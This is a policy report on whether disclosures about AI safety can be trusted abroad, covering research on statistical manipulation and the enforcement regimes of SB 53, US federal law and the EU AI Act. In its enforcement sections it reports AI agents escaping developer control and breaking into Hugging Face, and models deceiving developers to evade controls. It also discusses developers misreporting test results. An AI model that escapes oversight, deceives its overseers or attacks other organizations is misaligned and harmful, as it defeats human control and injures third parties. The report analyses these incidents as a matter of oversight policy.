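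Martinez accounts for many differences, including economic structure and level of development, that could lead autocracies to produce more GDP for the same amount of lighting. An earlier version of the paper, Martinez (2017), also found patterns that are harder to explain by such differences. The gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections and after countries had lost their eligibility for foreign aid, when they no longer benefited from looking poor. It also appeared only in those parts of GDP that rely on government information and that outsiders seldom verify.

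*Martinez (2022)*, an automated re-run of the published code, reproduced a central coefficient almost exactly, at 0.0216 against the original 0.022. This confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test whether night light is a good measure of economic output. A table in *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that researchers who use night lights differ considerably in which satellite they use, how they add up the light and which measure of output they compare it with. The direction of Martinez's result therefore deserves more confidence than the precise 35%.

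Democracies may also inflate their figures. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) compared democracies' reported growth with satellite images of night lights and found that an overstatement of about 1% was associated with a later 0.5% increase in the share of voters who intended to vote for the incumbent. However, growth that satellites miss could produce the same pattern. A boom in software or banking may add little light but make voters richer and presumably more content with the government. The finding is a reason to check democratic figures too, but it doesn't show that democracies inflate their figures as much as autocracies do.

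*Governments manipulate official statistics* (2024) examined which institutions might explain the gap between official GDP and the GDP predicted from night lights. Democracy and economic openness appeared to reduce manipulation, while decentralization increased it. But democracies differ from autocracies in their courts, newspapers, elections and statistical offices all at once. None of these studies compares two regulators that differ only in how well the law protects them from their government, so they can't show how much difference that protection makes.

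An inflated growth figure still contains information. A reader who knew that a country overstated its growth by 35% every year could divide by 1.35 to recover the true figure, and even without knowing the exact factor could usually tell a boom from a slump. Many AI disclosures don't allow this correction. If a developer reports that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, a foreign official has no figure to adjust.

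### A central government that wanted the truth

Local officials in China win promotion partly by meeting targets set by their superiors. In the early 2010s, these targets increasingly included cleaner air, but cities measured their own air and the central government did not validate the results they reported. A city could leave out its worst hours or report a lower number. The central government then built an automated network that sends readings to Beijing in real time and publishes hourly updates on websites and mobile apps. Most cities in the study joined it in 2013 or at the start of 2014.

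Cities kept the same equipment and method for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers wide, which make up much of urban smog), so a sudden jump in readings on the day a city joined would suggest that its earlier reports had been too low. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found an immediate and lasting increase of 35%.

The sample consisted of 654 monitoring stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic meter when monitoring was automated. The average after automation was roughly 100, so the old readings had hidden about a third of the pollution. Satellite measurements of haze showed no jump at the same dates, and neither did the monitors at American consulates in five Chinese cities. The jump in reported PM10 was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that joined exactly on Beijing's deadline.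 Those cities had less chance to hide earlier cheating by joining in a season when the air was improving.

Greenstone and colleagues could estimate the jump separately for 74 cities, and it was positive and statistically significant in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more. Underreporting was not clearly related to how many of a city's civil servants had corruption convictions. Officials with no record of taking bribes may still lie about a number that affects their careers.

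Beijing judged the cities' air by an index that depended on PM10 more than 90% of the time. When the monitors went online, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulfur dioxide showed no significant change. Officials had mainly falsified the PM10 readings. An AI developer would likewise have most reason to falsify the one test result that could delay a release. A foreign laboratory that reproduced the developer's scores on twenty other tests would therefore learn little about whether that result was accurate.

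The data improved without an independent regulator or court. The leadership of a party-state wanted to know what its subordinates were doing, so it committed more than 2 billion yuan to a system that bypassed them. It could do the same for AI by ordering developers to send incident logs straight to a central office. Officials in a city that depends on one large AI company for jobs and taxes may want to hide the company's accidents, while leaders in Beijing may be eager to hear about them.

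In 2008 the American embassy in Beijing began posting hourly readings of fine particles on Twitter, and consulates in four other cities later did the same. Their figures were more detailed than the official ones and typically higher, and Chinese citizens began to doubt the government's numbers. The central government built the new network partly to win back their trust. Nobody knows how much the foreign readings contributed, but the government became more truthful after it learned that people could check its figures.

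Local officials still found ways to cheat. A court in Xi'an later jailed environmental officials who had stuffed gauze into monitoring equipment to lower the readings. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) compares cities' GDP figures with their night lights to detect manipulation, and concludes that social media can reduce or encourage such falsification, depending on how engaged citizens are.

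Bypassing local officials also can't help when the central government itself wants to hide something. In August 2023, after youth unemployment had reached a record 21.3%, China's National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the figure. It resumed some months later with a new method that excluded students and gave a lower number. Better data collection would not have helped, because Beijing already had the figure under the old method and chose not to publish it.

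### Late news and missing documents

Officials can also distort what the public knows by delaying bad news, without falsifying any figures. In *Political Incentives to Suppress Negative Information*, Piotroski, Wong and Zhang (2015) looked for such delays among companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges. They chose two events when bad news about local companies would be especially awkward for provincial politicians: the Communist Party's five-yearly National Congress and the promotion of senior provincial leaders.

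Outsiders cannot observe news that a company holds back. But if a company saves up bad news, investors eventually receive it all at once and the share price collapses. If companies delay bad news around political events, there should therefore be fewer crashes than usual before the event and more afterwards.

Share prices followed this pattern, with unusually large falls less prominent in companies' returns before the events and more prominent afterwards. Newspapers also published fewer articles about the companies while bad news was apparently being withheld. The price pattern alone would be weaker evidence of suppression, since state-backed funds might buy shares to keep the market calm during a congress. The drop in newspaper coverage makes suppression more likely, though the study can't show how many reports were suppressed or who stopped them. Both the politicians and the companies may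 have wanted silence, so it is hard to separate capture by firms from control by the state here. The same would be true of an AI company whose success had become a matter of national prestige.

Short sellers bet that a stock's price will fall, so they have a strong incentive to investigate a company even when newspapers can't, and they may find some of its bad news. Deng, Jiang and Young (2017) compared Chinese stocks that regulators had opened to short selling with similar stocks in the same industry that remained closed to it. They linked short selling to less hoarding of bad news for political reasons.

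Incident reports might be prone to the same kind of delay. A government could wait six weeks to report an AI accident so that the news doesn't spoil a summit. Even if the report were accurate, it would come too late for a foreign government that needed to protect its networks during those six weeks. A reader abroad can look for such delays by comparing the date of each incident with the date of its report, and by checking whether reports become scarce before important political events. These checks would require many more incidents than any AI developer has reported so far.

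China's courts are a closer parallel to an AI disclosure law because a central authority ordered them to publish. Since 2014 the Supreme People's Court has required courts to post most of their judgments on a public website, China Judgments Online. The exceptions include cases involving state secrets or minors, and anything a court considers unsuitable for publication. Courts number their cases in sequence and publish totals, so researchers can estimate how many judgments are missing.

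Ma Chao, Yu Xiaohong and He Haibo, then at Tsinghua University, estimated in 2016 that Chinese courts had posted only about half of their decisions from the previous two years, with large differences between provinces. Benjamin Liebman and colleagues collected more than a million documents from Henan province for a study published in 2020, and also found large gaps that varied from court to court. Many of the gaps probably have ordinary explanations, such as overworked clerks or lawful exemptions. But researchers can't read the missing judgments, and a category as vague as "unsuitable" could include either a divorce or a successful lawsuit against a mayor.

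The later decline looks much more like a decision by higher authorities. By the Supreme People's Court's count, courts posted 19.2 million documents in 2020 and only about 5.1 million in 2023. Many judgments that had already been public, including politically sensitive ones, also disappeared from the website. Court officials cited concerns such as privacy and security, and the publication requirement remained in force throughout. A government can evidently cut much of the disclosure under a mandate without repealing it.

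Foreign governments can protect themselves to some extent by saving AI disclosures as soon as they appear. Legislators could also require incident reports and model filings to carry consecutive numbers. If a regulator published reports 1 to 14 and then 17, readers would know that two were missing, even if the regulator had good reason to keep their contents secret. The numbers would not reveal an incident that the developer never reported, and a dishonest regulator could renumber the reports before anyone saw them.

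*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* found evidence that some American local governments also skip air measurements on days when they expect high pollution. One monitor in Jersey City took about a third fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. A search of more than 1,300 U.S. monitors found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Like the Chinese cities, these local governments were measuring air quality for which they were responsible. Elections and independent courts had not removed the incentive to skip measurements, though the practice seems to have been less widespread than underreporting in China.

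### What carries over to AI

The percentages from these studies don't apply to AI. Random assignment of auditors would not necessarily cut false safety reports by 80%, and an autocracy would not necessarily exaggerate its developers' test scores by 35%. Researchers could measure those effects because an engineering college could sample the same chimney as the auditor and a satellite could photograph a whole country. Comparable independent measurements rarely exist for AI. When outsiders can repeat a test, the developer may have changed the model since the original test. Somebody may also have deleted the logs of an internal incident.

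Misreporting could be worse for AI than in the fields where researchers have measured it, because outsiders are less likely to detect a developer's internal incident. Chinese cities hid about a third of their smog even though satellites and residents could observe it. On the other hand, a city may have thousands of opportunities to slightly understate a figure, while a large AI accident is more likely to have witnesses, and sometimes victims in other countries with their own evidence.

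Some warning signs are visible in the reported figures alone. In Gujarat, auditors reported far too many readings just below the legal limit. In China, monthly PM10 readings became about 42% more variable after automation, which suggests that the earlier figures had been too smooth. A foreign reader could check whether a developer's results on dangerous capabilities repeatedly fall just below the level at which its own safety framework requires stronger precautions. That pattern would justify further questions but not an accusation, since a developer might honestly adjust its model until it passes. A handful of reports a year is also too few for much statistical analysis.

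Gujarat's lesson about who chooses the auditor is the most likely to carry over to AI, because the conflict of interest is the same. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer again has a reason to be lenient, whatever is being measured. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organizations can test the most advanced AI models. If only three evaluators are qualified, a developer can build close relationships with all of them, which makes random assignment much less effective. Accuracy checks may then matter more. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests without telling the first team which ones, and the regulator could pay the first team a bonus when its results match the second team's.

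A regulator could test the effect of independence from the firm by randomizing individual tests, letting the developer choose the evaluator for some and assigning one for the rest. It would randomize tests because there are too few developers to divide into two groups. If the assigned evaluators consistently found more hazards, this would be the first direct measurement of that effect for AI. No comparable experiment seems possible for independence from the state, since a government that suppresses reports is unlikely to let researchers randomize which ones it suppresses.

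The evidence on state control is therefore more useful for deciding which reports to doubt. The Chinese air-quality readings and unemployment figures suggest that a disclosure about an accident is more reliable when the accident embarrasses only a city or a company than when it embarrasses the leaders in Beijing.

Foreigners' trust also depends on whether they can see the data that the central government collects. The central government published the new air readings as they came in, so Chinese citizens could compare them with the sky and foreigners could compare them with the consulates' monitors. If it had kept the readings secret, it would have known just as much about the cities' smog, but people abroad would have had no new reason to believe the official figures. Confidential AI filings would likewise inform the government that collects them without giving foreigners more reason to believe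 what it reports.

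## Enforcement in the United States

No federal law requires American developers to disclose how safe their most capable models are. Individual states impose this requirement, chiefly California through SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws, which all combine transparency rules, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

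### From the developer to Sacramento

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report when it releases a new model. The developer may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, so a foreign reader can usually see that something is missing. It must also keep the full text for five years.

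Developers report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The public has no right to see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymized, aggregated information, according to the law firm ZwillGen. An Australian official reading it would learn roughly how many incidents developers had reported, but not whether OpenAI had reported any. The office may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to, so federal officials could learn of an incident too late to warn the Chinese government.

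Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach, and fines depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can act against a developer that publishes no framework, ignores the one it published, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk. Californians elect the attorney general, whom neither the governor nor the president can dismiss. The governor can, however, dismiss the director of Emergency Services at will.

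New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. An office in its Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and the elected attorney general can sue those that file false reports or none. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In Illinois, large developers will also need an independent audit every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first such requirement in any state. The audits could matter a great deal to a reader abroad. Suppose a foreign official is 70% confident that a developer is safe. As in the earlier worked example, a safe developer raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and without audits an unsafe developer's hazard comes to light 30% of the time. If nobody suppresses reports, 95% of safe developers and 70% of unsafe ones file a clean report, so a clean report raises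 the official's confidence only to about 76%. If audits doubled the detection rate to 60%, a clean report would raise the official's confidence to about 85%. These figures are illustrative, and audits would achieve much less if developers could choose and pay lenient auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did.

### What a violation costs

A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer that SB 53 fully covers. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) puts a contract that Anthropic signed with the Pentagon in July 2025 at $200 million. If a false report would save a contract of that size, the penalty for one violation would be 200 times too small to deter it, even if punishment were certain. Several violations would cost more, but no court has yet decided how to count them.

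Violating older laws can cost a developer more. California's unfair competition law allows penalties of only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and a similar one on false advertising, for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Investors can also sue a listed company that lies to them about a serious risk, and no official can call off their lawsuit. SB 53 may help these plaintiffs by making developers put dated safety promises in writing, which a court can later compare with what the developers did.

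### The break-in that SB 53 did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of California's SB 53. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most of the law's categories of critical incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this reveals a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

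A lower threshold would not have produced an early warning either, because a developer can't report an escape it hasn't noticed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued in November, announcing the case in the press release *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it ran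 its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. No court has ruled on these allegations.

The case shows that a prosecutor in a developer's home state is willing to act against one of the state's most valuable companies. It provides much less evidence about whether false disclosures can be detected under SB 53. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. The attorney general has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and suspicion, and in this case the victim raised the alarm.

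Fortune reported in February 2026 that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and read the framework differently. Developers write the frameworks they must follow, so they can avoid many violations by keeping the wording vague.

Employees are better placed than outsiders to know whether a report is false. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain workers who report catastrophic risks, but late amendments narrowed the group it protects, as Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who doubts that the law covers them may well keep quiet.

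*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report written with a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, defends the basic design of SB 53. Developers know the most about their models, so the law lets them choose their safety practices and gives public bodies the job of checking their claims. But the report also concludes that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's list of contributors shows how few people there are to do this work. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. Officials who may later want to work for a developer have some reason to be lenient with it.

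California has begun to hire for AI oversight, and Attorney General Bonta told Reuters that his office was setting up an AI accountability program (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). Other states are investigating too. Pennsylvania joined a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI about Hugging Face (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and Alabama issued its own subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). The attorneys general of Pennsylvania and Alabama are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. According to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), New York had served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states even before the attack.

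To hide an incident, a president or a company would have to persuade all of these prosecutors to drop it. Many attorneys general hope to become governors or senators, and suing a large technology company attracts attention. A foreign reader should therefore worry more that they will exaggerate an incident than that they will hide one, and should treat a complaint as one side's account until a court has tested it.

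### The president and the regulators

If Congress created a federal AI regulator with the usual powers, the president could dismiss its leaders for any reason. This follows from *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the Supreme Court decided 6–3 on 29 June 2026. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress had given the FTC's five commissioners staggered seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, because her service did not fit the administration's priorities.

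The Court held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be free to remove anyone exercising it. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes writing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. A regulator that compelled developers to disclose and punished false reports would exercise at least one of these powers. The ruling covered only the FTC, but similar protections at dozens of other commissions now look vulnerable. It also raised doubts in Europe about data transfers that rely on an independent FTC.

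On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, citing the bank's distinct historical tradition. The decision's immediate effect was only to leave in place an order reinstating a governor whom Trump had tried to remove, as the law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. A new AI agency would have no comparable history to support an exception.

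Congress could still make a federal regulator harder for a president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote, before a commission can act. Such rules could stop a president's appointees from harassing a developer without other members' support. But they would also make it harder for the commission to act at all, which would benefit a developer trying to hide an incident.

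Congress might also separate testing from punishment. Gibson Dunn points out that the Court left open whether the president must be able to dismiss officials in legislative agencies. Congress might therefore be able to create an AI testing office in its own branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, and protect its officials from dismissal by the president. The office could examine models and publish the results, but it probably couldn't fine anyone. State attorneys general could then act on its findings.

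The president has the power to start investigations as well as stop them. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (October 2026) cites reports that the FTC was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry may be entirely justified. But the commissioners now know that the president can dismiss them over it, so a foreign government has to consider whether the White House wanted particular findings.

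### The case for presidential control

The majority in *Slaughter* saw presidential control as a source of accountability. Voters can't remove a commissioner with a seven-year term, but they can replace the president who answers for the commissioner's decisions. An independent regulator can also be lazy or too friendly with the industry. If the head of an AI agency ignored repeated escapes, a president could appoint someone stricter the next day. Under the old rules, the country might have had to wait years for a replacement.

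This is a good argument about who should govern Americans, but it does less to reassure a foreign government. Voters can punish a president only for an incident they hear about, and the Constitution bars a second-term president from running again. Presidential elections come every four years, while an official abroad may need to know within days whether a report is true.

Presidential control also makes a regulator's record less useful for predicting future enforcement. Gibson Dunn expects policy to become more volatile from one administration to the next. If a federal AI regulator enforced the law strictly for three years, a foreign reader could conclude that the current president wanted strict enforcement, but would have to reassess after the next election.

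### Washington's attempts to override the states

State enforcement matters so much because little at the federal level could replace it. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily submit their models for federal evaluation, and the government need not publish the results. Duball reported in October that companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that Trump had laid out.

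Some proposals call for a regulator run by the industry itself. Brokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which can fine its members and is supervised by a federal agency. An AI version could recruit people who understand the models and pay them well. But the developers would be funding their own inspector, and the federal agency supervising it would probably answer to the president. The regulator could therefore depend on both the developers and the president, either of whom might want to hide an incident.

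The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission asked whether it could use its authority to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In December 2025 an executive order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither step repealed SB 53, which only California, Congress or the courts can remove.

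Developers can also challenge disclosure laws in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's training data law, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A successful suit could reduce the information available to foreign readers.

Congress poses the more serious threat to the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but the idea returned in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in the House, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would make large developers disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed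 at model development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

Senate negotiators produced a tougher draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

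Both drafts would change what another government could conclude from a clean report. Two audits a year would probably uncover more hazards than California does with subpoenas and press reports. But a president could dismiss the officials in charge, and state attorneys general would lose some of their power to act when the federal government didn't. A foreign government that trusted the White House would benefit from the change, while one that distrusted it might prefer to keep the weaker state laws. Congress could give both more confidence by adding federal audits and leaving state attorneys general free to sue.

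As of early December 2026, neither draft has become law. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January lapse. Democrats then take control of both houses and will be able to hold hearings and subpoena documents from agencies that the president controls. A new law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, punished a developer for refusing its terms, and the developer sued. The dispute was over a contract, but it is a good test of whether American courts would protect a company that resisted pressure over a disclosure.

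Anthropic's contract barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept, but it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This chronology comes from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post summarizing the court's opinion.

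The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, ruling that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security tasks. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defense work. Trump appointed both judges in the majority. The dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee, which makes the split harder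 to explain by party alone.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also says Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending as of 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

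The government cared a great deal about this dispute and still lost in one court, which is evidence of the rule of law. Anthropic also criticized the Pentagon publicly throughout and kept operating. But an executive with several legal powers can still restrict a company if only one of those powers survives in court. Anthropic's victory in San Francisco came five months after the designation and did not restore its defense business, because the second designation remained in force.

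This could discourage another developer from disclosing risks clearly. Suppose its tests showed that a model in military use sometimes ignored orders. SB 53 might require it to disclose the risk, but the Pentagon could treat the disclosure as a reason to exclude the model. A court might eventually rule that the exclusion was illegal retaliation, or it might accept that a model which ignores orders is a genuine security risk. The developer could lose far more than SB 53's maximum fine while waiting for a ruling. If it also thought the state was unlikely to discover the test results, it would have a strong reason to describe them vaguely.

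A foreign government should therefore be more skeptical of American disclosures about defense than of those about consumer products. Suppose again that safe developers raise a false alarm 5% of the time and that annual audits reveal 60% of hazards, but that fear of the Pentagon keeps half of the defense-related hazards out of the reports. A clean report would still raise the official's confidence from 70% to about 85% for a consumer model, but only to about 76% for a military one, the same as if the audits had never taken place.

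## Enforcement in the European Union

A developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, wherever it has its headquarters. Article 53 requires technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. For the most capable models, which the Act classifies as having "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to test for dangers and reduce them, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. Signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the regulator but have to publish at most a summary.

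### An office inside a political executive

The AI Office enforces these duties, but it is legally a function of the European Commission. Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*, any mention of the Office in the Act means the Commission. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, negotiates trade agreements and promotes European industry, and its president can make any of the 27 commissioners resign. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who speaks for the AI Office, is responsible for "technological sovereignty", which largely means making Europe less dependent on foreign technology.

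The national authorities that enforce many of the Act's other rules must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", according to the European Commission's *Article 70*. The Act does not require this of the AI Office. If a commissioner told the Office to leave a developer alone, the order might be scandalous, but it would not breach Article 70.

The difference is smaller than it looks, because Article 70 lets each country decide who appoints and dismisses its regulators. The EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. If France wanted to protect Mistral, the leading French developer, it would have to persuade the Commission, where it has one of 27 members. The AI Office is therefore fairly well protected from any single European government, but not from the EU's own political leaders.

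### Documents, tests and fines

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before anyone could punish a breach. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, usually starting with a request for documents. Article 91 of the AI Act allows it to request any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The request must specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

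The AI Office can test the model itself under *Article 92* of the AI Act if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the developer may have to give access to the source code, the model's weights, the servers that run it and anything else its own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass them.

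The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests, and must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. The developer can only object to the Commission's choice, whereas factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. Finding enough experts may be harder than ensuring their independence. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models.

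Article 93 allows the Commission to demand that a developer reduce a risk and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. None of these articles lets officials search a developer's offices.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. A developer can be fined, even if it was only negligent, for breaching its duties, refusing access to a model, ignoring a request for information or answering with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of California's SB 53. The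 full EU fine would deter a lie that protected a $200 million contract if the chance of punishment exceeded about 22%. However, the Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so a developer may expect to pay much less.

### What judges can correct

The EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings, show it the evidence and give it at least 21 days to reply.

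No court has yet heard a case about a fine on a general-purpose model, but the Commission's record in competition law shows that it can lose. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled fines of €1.06 billion on Intel and €997 million on Qualcomm. In September 2024 the Commission won a case over a €2.42 billion fine on Google, then eight days later lost another over a €1.49 billion fine. These cases can also take many years. The Commission fined Intel in 2009 and lost its final appeal over that fine in 2024.

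Courts are much less of a check when the Commission does nothing. It has wide discretion over which cases to open, and an outsider who suspects that OpenAI has filed a false report can't simply ask a court to order an investigation. Companies that build on a developer's model can complain to the AI Office, and the scientific panel can raise an alert, but neither can compel the Commission to act. A foreign reader can therefore be fairly confident that an EU penalty has survived, or could survive, a serious challenge, but can infer much less from the absence of a penalty.

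### The first four months

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers and covered both safety and copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may matter more than the requests if a developer is willing to lie.

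After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organizations, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies. The Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, summarizing a Euronews report). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

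Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Officially, it had only sent questions and was assessing the replies. This is quicker than the federal response in the United States, but so far the Commission has shown only that it will ask companies questions. It hasn't fined anyone under these rules, and a foreign official can't see whether the answers were honest.

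Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, which hardly fits a company preparing its next product. It also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. A test that should have stayed in a sealed environment but ended inside Hugging Face's systems doesn't fit either category neatly. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the escapes instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, European disclosures will reveal little about models that developers use only in-house.

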